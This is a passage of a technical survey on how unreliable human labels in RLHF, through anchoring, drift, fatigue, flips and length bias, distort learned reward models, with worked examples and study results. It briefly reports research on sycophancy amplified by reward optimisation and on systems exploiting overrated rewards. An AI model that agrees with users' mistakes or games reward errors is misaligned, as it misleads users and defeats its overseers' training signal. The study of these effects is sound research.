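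The quality of a chatbot's answer is surely more like toxicity than like age, so examples would probably help there too. But lower disagreement doesn't prove that the ratings became more accurate, because seven badly chosen examples could pull everyone towards the same wrong score.

A second experiment tested whether people also benefit from seeing their own earlier ratings. Each worker rated 20 items, and the tenth and twentieth were repeats of the first. On toxicity, workers who saw only the standard examples changed their rating of that item by 10.5 points out of 100 at the first repeat and 6.2 at the second. Those who also saw their other ratings changed it by 13.3 and then 9.0. Across the three tasks, showing people their past ratings had no significant effect on how much their consistency improved.

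Among the 30% of workers who had changed their answers most at first, those who had access to their earlier ratings improved more on toxicity and meals. These groups had only 12 to 15 workers each. People selected for an unusually large first change would also tend to change less the next time, whatever the interface showed them.

In the complete Goldilocks system, workers give each item a range instead of a point. The worker moves up the scale until an example no longer seems clearly lower than the item, then moves down from the top until an example no longer seems clearly higher. The width of the range shows how precisely the worker can place the item. Rating ten items for toxicity this way took about ten minutes, compared with four minutes for ordinary ratings and just over eight for comparing every pair.

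Even the slider's handle could act as an anchor, because it has to start somewhere. Han, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Baby Bear*, had workers judge the sentiment of 100 product reviews with a slider or by clicking on a blank line. The slider ratings agreed more closely, with an intraclass correlation (a reliability coefficient for numerical ratings) of 0.74 against 0.64. Some of that agreement might have come from the handle pulling everyone towards the same starting point. The slider ratings did not appear less accurate, since both sets of ratings correlated 0.88 with the reviewers' own star ratings.

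### Drift

Raters forget the examples from their training, develop habits and get used to whatever they have been reading. If they commonly anchor to recent items, their standards should drift whenever the items change. When a project collects feedback on successive versions of a model, for example, raters see better answers every month. A contrast effect would then make them stricter, so an answer that earned a 4 in March might earn a 3 in September.

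Even trained raters often drift when they score essays. In a 2000 study by Congdon and McQueen, 16 raters scored the writing of 8,285 primary school pupils over seven days, and ten were significantly harsher or more lenient on the last day than on the first. A single correction for each rater's severity, such as subtracting that person's overall average, would not have removed this drift.

Drift can also be sudden. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of a rhetorical habit in research writing, two annotators marked the passages they found annoying. One annotator, who labelled the two batches on different days, marked 5.6% of passages from recent papers in the first batch and 10.0% in the second. The rate was flat within each batch, so the change happened between sessions, possibly because the researchers had already analysed the first batch by then.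 The passages appeared in random order, so the change affected every group of papers about equally and did little harm to comparisons between groups.

The rater model shows what drift can do to a ranking. Take two answers with true quality 3.0 and 3.4, and a rater with a sensitivity of 1 whose offset falls from +0.5 at the start of a project to −0.5 at the end. Leaving out random noise, the scores depend on when the rater sees each answer:

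| | Quality 3.0 | Quality 3.4 | Which scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker answer early, better answer late | 3.5 | 2.9 | The weaker one |
| Both side by side, early | 3.5 | 3.9 | The better one |
| Both side by side, late | 2.5 | 2.9 | The better one |

When the rater judges both answers together, a changing offset cancels out just as a fixed one does. This is probably the best argument for judging answers side by side in a long project.

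### Gold items and hidden repeats

Projects that need absolute scores can track drift by mixing gold items, which have an agreed label, into the ordinary work. Because the quality of a gold item doesn't change, any lasting change in its score must come from the rater. Suppose two gold answers have a true quality of 2 and 4. A rater who scores them 2.5 and 4.5 in the first week and 1.5 and 3.5 in the tenth has become stricter by one point. If the later scores are instead 3 and 4, the gap has halved, so the rater has lost sensitivity. Gold items therefore need to cover the whole range of quality, because if they were all good answers, both kinds of change would appear only as a higher or lower score.

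Small drifts take many gold items to detect. If random error has a standard deviation of 0.4 points, eight gold items early on and eight later will easily reveal a drift of a full point, but detecting a drift of 0.2 points would take about 32 in each period. Once the organisers know the size of the drift, they can subtract it. If each session contains a random sample of items, they can instead subtract the session's average score, without using gold items.

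Step labels need the same kind of check, and the PRM800K project retested its labellers in every round. Gold comparisons can reveal a loss of sensitivity but not a change in offset.

When nobody knows the right label, hidden repeats of ordinary items can be used to check annotators. *Consistency is Key* (2023) found that annotators contradicted their earlier labels when they returned to the same items over time in four language tasks. A changed label could reflect drift, carelessness or the lack of a real opinion. Drift differs from the other two in that a drifting rater changes more labels in one direction than the other.

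The study of annoying passages shows how weak this test can be. Each annotator saw 80 repeats. One kept the same label on 61 of them and the other on 67. The annotator whose rate of "annoying" labels rose from 5.6% to 10.0% changed two labels to "annoying" and none away from it, which is too few to show drift. Even if all 80 repeats had compared the first day with the second, a rise of that size would have changed only three or four labels. The researchers found the rise by plotting the overall rate over time, which needs no repeats if the items come in random order.

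### Fatigue and vigilance

Research on fatigue in monotonous judging began with radar work during the Second World War, when the British psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer move around a blank clock face in small steps and press a key whenever it made a rare double step. They missed about 16% of the double steps in the first half-hour and about 26% in the second. Looking for the wrong step in mostly correct mathematics is a somewhat similar task, though reading a proof is much more engaging.

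People who miss more signals may be just as able to tell a signal from its absence, but less willing to report one. Signal detection theory, which psychologists later applied to such tasks, separates these two factors. Suppose a labeller forms an impression of how wrong each step of a solution is. These impressions average 0 for sound steps and 2 for faulty steps, both with a standard deviation of 1, and the labeller flags any step whose impression exceeds 1.

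| Labeller | Faulty steps caught | Sound steps wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 84% | 16% |
| Later, more reluctant to flag (threshold 1.5) | 69% | 7% |
| Later, less sensitive (faulty steps average 1.5) | 69% | 16% |

Both changes, greater reluctance to flag mistakes and lower sensitivity to them, double the share of mistakes that the labeller misses, but only reluctance reduces false alarms. In many vigilance experiments, people mostly became more reluctant to report a signal. Raja Parasuraman reported in 1979 that sensitivity fell when items came quickly and people had to compare each one with a standard they remembered. If the same is true of annotation, labellers should lose more sensitivity when they rate single items quickly than when they compare items side by side, but his experiments used simple signals, not text.

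### Fatigue among crowd workers

The evidence from annotation is mixed. In *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2024) analysed 44,550 labels from 908 people who each judged up to 50 tweets. People were about 2.8 percentage points less likely to call the fiftieth tweet hate speech than the first, and 4.5 points less likely to call it offensive. Beck and colleagues suggest that tiredness or boredom may be responsible.

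The cause of the decline is uncertain. All fifteen people assigned to a batch saw the tweets in the same order, so only 60 different tweets appeared in fiftieth place. The later tweets may have been milder by chance, and the main analysis understates how likely that is because it treats the labels as independent. Beck and colleagues acknowledge that a failure of randomisation could have produced the decline.

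Their experiment also partly tests fatigue. One group labelled all its tweets for offensive language and then for hate speech. In the second round, hate speech labels fell by about 6 points from the first tweet to the last. Another group did the two rounds in the opposite order, and its offensive language labels fell by less than 1 point in the second round. If fatigue were the main cause, the offensive language labels should have fallen more.

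In other short sessions, people improved. The careful workers who scored translations relied less on their previous score by the end of 100 items, and people who rated toxic comments became more consistent over the course of 20. Practice probably outweighs fatigue at first. None of these studies followed people through a full working day.

### Where readers stop reading

People may skip some of the work long before they are tired. De Langis and colleagues recorded how crowd workers read pairs of chatbot answers before choosing the more helpful one. The text was blurred until workers moved the mouse over it. Three people judged each of the 1,000 pairs, which averaged 356 words including the prompt.

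Workers seldom skipped the start of an answer but skipped increasingly more towards the end. They skipped about 22 words of the answer they rejected and 16 of the one they chose, even though the rejected answers were slightly shorter on average. It seems that many people decide partway through and then stop reading the answer they reject. They could then miss a mistake or an excellent point in the last paragraph, and the label would reflect the whole answer less well.

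But reading less was not associated with less reliable choices. Pairs of workers who agreed had covered 58% of the words, and pairs who disagreed had covered 57%. Nobody reaches 100%, because readers pass over short words too quickly for those words to be counted. Stopping early can be sensible when one answer is obviously worse.

Workers who agreed were more likely to go back to a part they had already read, and most of those who did so ended on the answer they chose, as if to confirm the decision. Workers who disagreed were more likely to go back and forth between the two answers, and they read more slowly, at 338 milliseconds per word against 315. Slow reading here seems to be a sign that the two answers were close in quality, not that the worker took special care. A project that discarded the fastest labels as careless might therefore lose many correct labels on easy pairs.

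Each person judged only ten pairs, so the study can't show how fatigue changes the way people read. The same method could show this if workers kept judging pairs for several hours.

### Why comparisons don't cure fatigue

Comparisons still become less reliable when a rater becomes less sensitive to differences in quality. At a sensitivity of 1, answers of quality 3.0 and 3.4 feel 0.4 points apart. If sensitivity halves, that gap shrinks to 0.2 points, but the random error stays the same. If the error on each answer has a standard deviation of 0.4, the rater's chance of choosing the better answer falls from 76% to 64%. A majority vote would need about four times as many of these less sensitive raters to be equally reliable.

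Careless answering can produce exactly the same result on this pair. A rater who judges as well as before but flips a coin on 47% of pairs will also be right 64% of the time. An easy pair, such as answers of quality 3.0 and 4.6, tells the two apart:

| Rater | Close pair (3.0 and 3.4) | Easy pair (3.0 and 4.6) |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh | 76% | 99.8% |
| Half the sensitivity | 64% | 92% |
| Guesses on 47% of pairs | 64% | 76% |

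Most attention checks are deliberately easy so that nobody fails one unfairly. They catch people who guess, but a tired rater who still tries will pass most of them. To detect when raters have become less sensitive to differences, a project also needs gold pairs whose responses are fairly close in quality. Rest or shorter sessions may help a tired rater, but someone who isn't reading the responses may need to leave the project.

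### Strain and shared shifts in preference

Hours of distressing material might change what raters want from an answer, and not only how carefully they read. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that raters under sustained strain may come to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation over ones that move on to practical advice. If a fraction $f$ of labels comes from raters in this state, and the state raises the chance of preferring the comforting answer by $\delta$, the pooled preference becomes

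$$\bar p = p_0 + f\,\delta$$

where $p_0$ is the preference without strain. With their illustrative values of 20% and 15 percentage points, a pair that should split 50–50 would split 53–47.

Asking raters to compare two answers doesn't remove this bias, because the strain changes how they weigh the answers against each other. Hiring more people who work under the same conditions doesn't help either, since they would share the bias.

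So far this is a hypothesis. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk report no measurements, and they note that the evidence of psychological strain comes mainly from content moderation and safety labelling, with little from preference ranking. Their most direct prediction is that raters favour validating answers more as they are exposed to more disturbing content. Testing it would require rating histories that only AI developers and their contractors have. They also plan a pilot study that would measure the emotional style of three versions of an open model on 200 prompts. The pilot could show whether their measures of style work, but not whether the raters caused any difference in style.

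The same shortage of data limits nearly everything known about anchoring, drift and fatigue in reward labelling. The measurements come mostly from people judging tones, translations, tweets, pupils' essays and photographs of food. Among the studies in this section, only de Langis and colleagues' recorded people choosing between chatbot answers, and its sessions were too short to show drift or fatigue. Many developers probably already log rater identities and timestamps, which are enough to check whether preferences change during a session, whether they jump when the instructions change, and whether the preferences of raters who work the same shift move together.

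## How do unreliable labels change the learned reward?

A reward model learns people's mistakes along with their judgments. Random errors mostly shrink the differences between scores, and collecting more labels makes up for much of the damage. If raters favor some feature of the answers, such as length, the reward model learns to reward that feature, and more labels don't help.

### Random flips in comparisons

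Say a careful rater prefers answer B to answer A with probability $p$, and each label then has a chance $e$ of coming out reversed, through a misclick or a lapse of attention. A label favours B if the rater preferred B and the label survived, or if the rater preferred A and the label flipped:

$$P(\text{label favours } B) = (1-e)\,p + e\,(1-p) = (1-2e)\,p + e$$

Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, start from the same formula. The Bradley-Terry loss is lowest when the model's predicted probability equals the share of labels that favour B. With enough data, the learned gap between the two scores is therefore the logarithm of the odds in the labels, whatever the odds were in people's heads. With 20% flips:

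| True score gap | Careful raters who prefer B | Labels that favour B | Learned gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.1% | 63.9% | 0.57 |
| 2 | 88.1% | 72.9% | 0.99 |
| 4 | 98.2% | 78.9% | 1.32 |
| Unlimited | 100% | 80% | 1.39 |

The better answer still scores higher when fewer than 50% of labels are flipped. At 50%, each answer in a pair is preferred equally often, so the model can't learn which is better. *PaTaRM* (2025) reports this failure in a Bradley-Terry model trained with half its labels flipped.

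Unreliable labels distort the spacing of the rewards much more than their order. A true gap of 4 ends up only a third larger than a true gap of 2, so a system trained on this reward will undervalue large improvements. The gaps implied by the labels also no longer add up. If C beats B by 2 and B beats A by 2, then C beats A by 4, but the labels imply gaps of 0.99, 0.99 and 1.32. No three scores fit all of these gaps, so the model can only approximate them.

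Random errors distort the learned reward less when they fall mainly on close pairs. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, simulate such errors by multiplying the true reward gap between two answers by a constant before applying the logistic function. With a constant of 0.5, true gaps of 2 and 4 become 1 and 2, which preserves the order of the answers and the ratio between the gaps. Real raters probably make both kinds of error, since they confuse similar answers and also misclick on easy pairs.

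### A liking for length

Suppose a concise answer's true reward is 0.5 higher than a long answer's, so careful raters prefer it 62% of the time. If 30% of labels go to the longer answer regardless of quality, the concise answer wins only 0.7 × 62%, or 44%, of the labels. The learned reward gap is then −0.26, so the reward model scores the worse answer higher.

Randomly flipping 30% of the labels would have left the concise answer with 55% of them and a reward gap of 0.20, even though the bias toward length changes only about 19% of the labels. The bias does more harm because all its errors favor the longer answer. A larger dataset would make the 44% estimate more precise but would not correct it.

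One proposed remedy, from Xu and colleagues, lets the flip rate vary between pairs, depending on features such as the answers' average length and the difference between their lengths. But for a given pair, the rate is the same whichever answer the rater preferred, so the model can describe a rater who finds long answers confusing but not one who favors them.

*Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) provides some direct evidence of labeling errors in Anthropic's HH-RLHF, a dataset that many researchers use. Four annotators rechecked 100 pairs that a detection method had flagged for length bias and judged 47 of the labels wrong, compared with 13 in a random 100. Two of the annotators also co-wrote the paper, and people can reasonably disagree about what is helpful, but the difference is large.

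Reward models can also amplify patterns in human preferences. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that certain surface features often tracked the models' preferences more closely than they tracked people's.

When raters share a bias, a dataset also contains less independent information than its size suggests. In an illustration by Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 between the labels of people in the same group. The effective number of independent raters is 1,000 / (1 + 199 × 0.1), or about 48. Nobody has measured this correlation among RLHF raters, so the true figure could be much higher.

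### Generous, strict and insensitive raters

A reward model trained on ratings with squared error learns the average rating for each kind of answer. In the earlier example, one rater scores solutions of quality −1, 0 and 1 as 2, 3 and 4, and the other scores them as 3.5, 4 and 4.5. If each rates a random half of the solutions, the averages are 2.75, 3.5 and 4.25. These averages rank the solutions correctly, and the difference in the raters' generosity only adds noise.

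Differences in rater strictness can distort the learned reward when solutions aren't assigned to raters at random. If a generous rater gives the worst solutions an average of 3.5 and a strict rater gives the middling ones an average of 3, the reward model will learn to reward whatever distinguishes the worst solutions. This could easily happen in a project that sends coding questions to one team and casual conversation to another, at least for comparisons between the two subjects.

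When some raters change their scores more than others in response to what they value, they have more influence on the average. Suppose one person rates accurate responses 2 points higher than inaccurate ones, and another rates friendly responses half a point higher than unfriendly ones. Accuracy will affect their average rating four times as much as friendliness. If they compared pairs of responses instead, each person's choice would count equally.

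### When ratings mislead and comparisons don't

In *Provable Benefits of Policy Learning from Human Preferences in Contextual Bandit Problems*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2023) worked out mathematically when comparisons have the advantage. They studied a contextual bandit, in which a system sees a situation, takes one action and receives one reward, much as a chatbot answers a single prompt. They assumed finitely many situations and actions, and a system that learns from a fixed dataset.

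A rating is a function of the true reward $r$ and random noise, and $\bar h(r)$ is the average rating for an answer worth $r$. Ji and colleagues assume that $\bar h$ always rises with $r$, so raters get the order right on average. Their main example is $\bar h(r) = r^2$, which describes raters who are hard on weak answers. Answers worth 0.1 and 0.2 get average ratings of 0.01 and 0.04, so a difference of 0.1 shrinks to 0.03.

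The learner is deliberately pessimistic. It averages the ratings for each action and subtracts a penalty that is larger when there are few ratings, so that an action doesn't win through one lucky score. The table shows how far the learner's choices can fall short of the best ones, where $n$ is the number of labels:

| Feedback | What the data cover | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| Biased ratings | The best actions, others patchily | May never disappear |
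| Biased ratings, with $\bar h(r)=r^2$ | Every action equally | Can shrink as slowly as $n^{-1/4}$ |
| Unbiased Bradley-Terry comparisons | The best actions, with suitable comparisons | Shrinks at least as fast as about $n^{-1/2}$ |

Halving the shortfall takes sixteen times as much data at a rate of $n^{-1/4}$ and four times as much at $n^{-1/2}$.

The permanent failure comes from the noise. Ji and colleagues allow occasional enormous errors, but the learner sets its penalty from the variance alone. An action with only a few ratings can then have an average so high that the penalty doesn't cancel it. Knowing the full distribution of the noise would fix this, but the learner would still learn slowly because of the bias. Errors can't be that large on a scale from 1 to 5, so the result seems more relevant to open-ended magnitude estimates, where some scores differed by a factor of 10,000.

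The comparisons in the table have no bias because the Bradley-Terry model assumes none. Ji and colleagues therefore ran a second analysis in which people compare items by the distorted value $\bar h(r)$. It covers a choice between two actions whose average ratings lie between 0 and 1, with no extreme errors in the noise. The number of ratings needed to find the better action was less than $0.25\sigma^2$ times the number of comparisons, where $\sigma^2$ measures the size of the noise. Ratings therefore need fewer labels than comparisons unless $\sigma^2$ is above 4, which is very large for a one-point scale.

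So the theory favours comparisons only if people are less biased or less noisy when they compare. Ji and colleagues think the practical success of comparisons suggests that they are, which is reasonable, but it won't hold for every task. In *SoliReward* (Lian, Zhong and colleagues, 2025), five annotators agreed more when they passed or failed single AI-generated videos (alpha = 0.49) than when they compared two (0.35).

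The theory also leaves out any preference for longer answers. It assumes that an answer's average rating depends only on its true reward, so two equally good answers always get the same average rating, whatever their lengths.

### Missed mistakes in step labels

If a labeller misses the sign error in step 9 of solution A, steps 10 to 14 also look correct, so one mistake produces six wrong labels. Similarly, under Uesato and colleagues' rule, wrongly marking step 4 as incorrect also marks steps 5 to 8 as incorrect, even though they are sound.

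These errors limit step scores much as flips limit score gaps. Suppose labellers miss 20% of mistakes and wrongly flag 2% of sound steps. A well-trained reward model will give an obvious mistake a 20% chance of being correct and a sound step a 98% chance. If engineers multiply the step probabilities, a 14-step solution with one obvious mistake scores about 0.15, the same as a flawless solution with 93 steps.

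Automatic labels have their own pattern of errors. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied labels made by having a model finish a solution several times from a given step. The step counts as correct if at least one of eight attempts reaches the right answer. A capable model often corrects an earlier mistake, so wrong steps get labeled correct. In the earlier example, where one of eight attempts succeeded from step 9, the sign error would count as correct. A sound step can also be labeled wrong if a weak model fails every attempt from there.

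Xie and colleagues first used a language model to find attempts that succeeded only by correcting the step in question, and counted those as failures. They then trained a reward model repeatedly, replacing any label that differed greatly from the model's score with that score.

| Training labels | Average score on ProcessBench | Right answers when choosing from eight solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Original automatic labels | 30.4 | 71.5% |
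| After removing self-corrected successes | 44.3 | 74.7% |
| After repeated relabelling as well | 57.4 | 75.9% |

The ProcessBench score combines accuracy on faulty and sound solutions. On grade-school problems, the model trained on the original labels handled 93% of sound solutions correctly but only 33% of faulty ones, as we would expect if many mistakes in its training data had been labelled as correct. Relabelling raised accuracy on faulty solutions to 66%.

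In the last column, choosing with the original reward model was slightly less accurate than taking the solver's most likely answer, which was right 72.7% of the time. Taking the most common of the eight answers, which needs no reward model, gave 75.8%.

### Training on deliberately damaged labels

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) trained reward models on the 160,800 comparisons in HH-RLHF after randomly swapping between 0% and 50% of the labels. Swapping 10% lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. The average score gap between the preferred and rejected answers shrank much sooner. It halved when 16% of the labels were swapped for a small model and 33% for a larger one.

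This is roughly what the flip formula predicts, since flips preserve order and compress gaps. Under the formula, the gap would halve by the time 25% of labels were swapped, if not earlier, so the larger model kept more of its gap than an exact fit to its labels would have. Random errors can also strengthen an existing bias. The models' rewards became more correlated with length as noise increased. For the smaller model, the correlation rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% swapped.

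Wu also swapped 30% of the labels selectively. Swapping labels on the clearest pairs left most of the signal intact, while swapping them on the closest pairs nearly destroyed it. People do get close pairs wrong, but the second test is harsher than real rater error because Wu reversed every close pair, whereas raters who can't tell two answers apart still choose the better one about half the time.

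*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) replaced some of its graded preference labels with random ones. Accuracy on RewardBench fell from 84.3% to 80.4% with a quarter of the labels random, 75.7% with half and 53.2% with all of them. A random label often points the right way by luck, so fewer labels pointed the wrong way than were replaced. When the researchers instead shifted labels systematically along the scale, accuracy stayed between 80.8% and 84.6%, so a systematic error does little harm if it treats all answers alike.

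More data helps with random noise. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), noise changed 33.6% of 300,000 comparison labels, and the results still followed the same scaling curve as with clean labels, though a little less closely. The paper suggests that averaging out the noise requires extra comparisons.

The best training method may also depend on how many labels are wrong. In simulations with 40,000 comparisons and error rates from 5% to 38%, Sun and colleagues compared the Bradley-Terry model with a plain classifier that labels each winner good and each loser bad. Bradley-Terry chose better answers when fewer than 10% of labels were wrong, and the classifier did better above that.

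### Why measured accuracy has a ceiling

Researchers usually test a reward model on comparisons they kept out of training, and those labels contain errors too. If a share $t$ of the test labels is wrong and the model is truly right on a share $a$ of pairs, its measured accuracy is

$$(1-2t)\,a + t$$

as long as the model's errors are independent of the raters'. A perfect model scores $1-t$.

Wu reports that researchers agreed with the HH-RLHF annotators 63% of the time. If both were equally accurate and all pairs equally hard, each was right about 75% of the time, and a perfect reward model would score about 75% against the annotators' labels. Models that are actually right on 80% and 90% of pairs would score 65% and 70%. The noise halves the difference, which also helps explain why accuracy hardly changed in Wu's experiment. Taking the majority vote of three such raters for each test pair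 would raise a perfect model's score to about 85%.

Shared bias also distorts the test. If raters favour length in both the training and the test data, a model that has learned to reward length will score higher for it, so reducing the bias may look like a failure. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites work in which two methods of reducing length bias lowered overall accuracy on human preferences and more than doubled failures on prompts where people favoured the longer answer. Some of those people surely wanted the extra detail and others were biased towards length, but accuracy alone can't distinguish the two groups.

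### What optimisation does to the errors

Training on a reward favors high-scoring answers, and an answer can score highly because it is good or because the reward model overrates it. Suppose true quality and the reward model's error are independent and both have a standard deviation of 1. The best-scoring of 100 answers will on average score about 3.5 above the mean, with half of that coming from error. Choosing it is still worthwhile, but quality improves by only about 1.8.

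Wu's experiment tested the extreme case, in which half of the labels used to train the reward models were swapped. When these models were used to pick the best of up to 64 answers, the picks were no better than random ones, according to a model trained on the original labels. The corrupted models' own scores kept rising as the number of answers grew, so a developer watching only those scores would have thought the answers were improving.

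Errors that favour a type of answer grow more predictably. Reinforcement learning usually includes a penalty for moving away from the original model. In the ideal solution, the probability of an answer is proportional to its original probability multiplied by $e^{r/\lambda}$, where $r$ is the answer's reward and $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty. In Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's earlier example, strained raters tip an even vote to 53–47 in favour of the more comforting answer, which creates a reward gap of 0.12. If the two answers were equally likely initially, a system chooses the comforting one 53% of the time with $\lambda = 1$, as often as the raters did, and 77% of the time with $\lambda = 0.1$.

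Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, tested this kind of amplification on questions where the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with public reward models. Agreement earned the higher average reward on 30–40% of the questions. Choosing the highest-scoring reply from a larger set made agreement more common on those questions and rarer on the rest. They didn't trace the preference for agreement to particular raters, so it is plausible, but not shown, that the preference came from human labels.

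Their analysis implies that random noise can change which kind of reply has the higher average reward. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the average reward gap between agreeing and correcting replies is the average log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing reply, taken across pairs with one of each. Suppose raters prefer the agreeing reply 60–40 on nine pairs out of ten, and reject it 99–1 on the tenth because it is dangerous. The average is −0.09, so correcting replies have a slightly higher average reward. If 5% of labels flip at random, the 99–1 vote becomes 94–6 and the average rises to +0.05. The order within each pair hasn't changed, but if the reward model fits these votes, weak optimisation will now push the system towards agreement.

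One defence is to stop the reward model from giving a few videos unusually high scores. Lian and colleagues added pairs of passing videos to their training data, with a target of 50% for each video. The loss then grows as the two scores move apart, which flattens spikes in the reward that a video generator could exploit, but the reward model also learns less about which good videos are better.

### Statistical corrections

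Standardising each rater's scores removes differences in generosity, but a person with few ratings has an unreliable average. *PEBS* therefore estimates each rater's offset and sensitivity and moves the estimates towards those of the whole group. A rater's own estimate gets the weight

$$\omega = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + V}$$

where $\tau^2$ is how much raters truly vary and $V$ is the uncertainty in this person's estimate. If both are 100 and someone appears to score 10 points high, the method corrects by 5.

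Across 1,394 people in the PRISM data, making separate estimates for each person and adjusting for how they used the rating scale reduced the typical error in predicting a person's score from 25.5 to 23.3 points out of 100. Separate estimates without the adjustment reached 23.7, so most of the improvement came from treating people individually. The adjustment can't improve accuracy on comparisons, since rescaling one person's scores doesn't change which answer that person is predicted to prefer. Most of the error remained, so how people used the scale was evidently not the main reason their scores were hard to predict.

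For comparisons with a known flip rate, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a loss that cancels the flips on average:

$$L_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{(1-e)\,L(\text{label}) - e\,L(\text{reversed label})}{1-2e}$$

When 20% of labels are flipped, the corrected loss is 1.33 times the loss for the recorded label minus a third of the loss for the opposite label. The correction divides by $1-2e$, where $e$ is the fraction of labels flipped. This division also magnifies chance variation, and it is impossible when half the labels are flipped because the divisor is zero.

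Overestimating the label error rate is risky. Suppose the true rate is 10% but the engineers assume 20%. If the true reward gap between two answers is 2, the better answer gets 80.5% of the labels. The correction then implies that careful raters would prefer it 101% of the time, which is impossible, so the loss pushes the learned gap up without limit.

Raters differ, so other methods estimate a flip rate for each one. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) describes a model in which rater $k$ reports the preference implied by the scores with probability $q_k$. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) estimates how often each rater reports a win, a tie or a loss for each possible true preference. It alternates between inferring the true preferences from the labels and using those preferences to update its estimates of the raters. Raters whose labels usually match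 the inferred preferences get more weight.

If a model allows raters to be systematically wrong, the labels alone don't determine its scores. Reversing every score and assuming that every reliable rater is systematically wrong fits the labels equally well. To choose between the two versions, researchers have to assume that most raters are better than chance or supply some answers they trust.

### When a correction silences a minority

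That assumption becomes dangerous when people want different things. Ten raters could all report their preferences without error, with seven always preferring brief answers and three always preferring thorough ones. A method that assumes one true preference will probably settle on brevity and treat the other three raters as wrong every time. If it also allows for raters who consistently choose the worse answer, it will count those three raters' votes as evidence for brevity. In both cases, the learned reward favors brevity as if all ten raters had preferred it.

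Weighting raters by their own consistency is safer. The three who like thorough answers would pass a test with hidden repeats, while a careless rater would fail. This weighting still penalises people whose views are unsettled or depend on context, and it doesn't correct a consistent bias.

Another option is to keep the disagreement in the data. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) trains on the share of raters who chose each answer instead of the majority's choice. A 70–30 split then produces a score gap of about 0.85, whereas a majority label would treat it like a unanimous vote. But the same gap would result if each rater slightly preferred brevity and chose the shorter answer 70% of the time. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that pairwise choices alone can't reveal the mix of preferences behind them, and that doing so requires rankings of at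 least three answers.

*Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) predicts a distribution of scores for each answer. The predicted distributions had several peaks more often when human ratings of the answer were more polarised, so they capture some real disagreement. Developers of a chatbot that gives everyone the same answer still have to choose which peak to aim for.

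## When does finer feedback produce a better reward model?

Finer feedback helps most when a coarse label would usually be the same for good and bad behaviour. It helps much less when the coarse label is already a detailed score, or when raters can't make the finer judgment reliably. It also takes time to collect, and sometimes a program can check the final answer without a rater.

### Splitting an episode into segments

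Du and colleagues analyze mathematically how much segment labels help. They divide an episode of $H$ steps into $m$ equal segments and give the system one label per segment. They measure success by regret, which here means the total reward the system misses while learning.

With thumbs-up or thumbs-down labels, the chance of a thumbs-up is a logistic function of the segment's total reward. If no step is worth more than $r_{\max}$, the upper limit they prove on regret contains the factor

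$$\exp\left(\frac{H r_{\max}}{2m}\right)$$

When $H r_{\max}$ is 8, this factor is 55 with one label per episode, 7.4 with two segments and 2.7 with four. Du and colleagues also prove that no learning method can avoid an exponential factor of nearly this size.

The factor comes from the flat ends of the logistic curve, where almost every label is the same. Suppose good driving earns 8 points a trip and slightly worse driving earns 7, spread evenly over the trip. The table shows how many trips of each kind raters must label before the gap in thumbs-up rates is twice its standard error:

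| Segments per trip | Thumbs-up, better driving | Thumbs-up, worse driving | Trips needed | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.97% | 99.91% | 15,000 | 15,000 |
| 2 | 98.2% | 97.1% | 720 | 1,400 |
| 4 | 88.1% | 85.2% | 280 | 1,100 |
| 8 | 73.1% | 70.6% | 320 | 2,500 |
| 16 | 62.2% | 60.8% | 540 | 8,600 |

Regret is counted in episodes, so the theory ignores the effort of collecting extra labels. In this example, four segments would be worthwhile even if that effort were counted, because they reduce the number of labels as well as the number of trips. Sixteen segments are worse than four, because each label is still noisy but covers only a sixteenth of the difference. Short segments also help a system work out which steps earned the reward, a benefit the table leaves out. In Du and colleagues' simulations of 100-step episodes, regret fell rapidly as the number of segments grew.

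The example also assumes that raters would approve a trip worth zero points half the time. If they raised their standard to 7.5 points, they would approve 62% of the better trips and 38% of the worse ones, and 31 whole-trip labels of each kind would be enough. A project whose raters approve nearly everything could therefore try a stricter standard before paying for more labels.

With summed scores, by contrast, where each label is a segment's total reward plus noise, the best achievable regret hardly depends on the number of segments. Du and colleagues assume that every step adds its own independent error. If each step's error has a variance of 1, the score for a 100-step episode has an error variance of 100. Four 25-step scores have an error variance of 25 each, which also adds up to 100. The goal is to maximise the episode's total reward, and splitting the episode provides no more information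 about that total. In the simulations, regret barely changed with the number of segments.

Nobody has measured whether human errors add up this way. If a person's score is off by about one point whatever the length of the clip, splitting an episode into four segments and adding their scores gives a total with four times the error variance of a single score. If people forget the middle of a long episode, as the research on peaks and endings suggests, splitting could make the total more accurate. The theory can't settle this, because its noise model is an assumption and its experiments use simulated labels.

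Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation*, extend the results to problems with too many situations to list, where the system describes each situation by shared features. They find the same contrast between thumbs-up labels and summed scores. They also let the system choose where to cut each episode, and for a given number of segments their bound is lowest when the segments are equally long. Cutting an episode worth up to 8 points into segments worth up to 5, 1, 1 and 1, instead of four worth up to 2 each, roughly doubles the part of the bound that reflects the flat ends of the curve, because the long segment is so uninformative. Equal segments also did best in their simulations with four and six segments.

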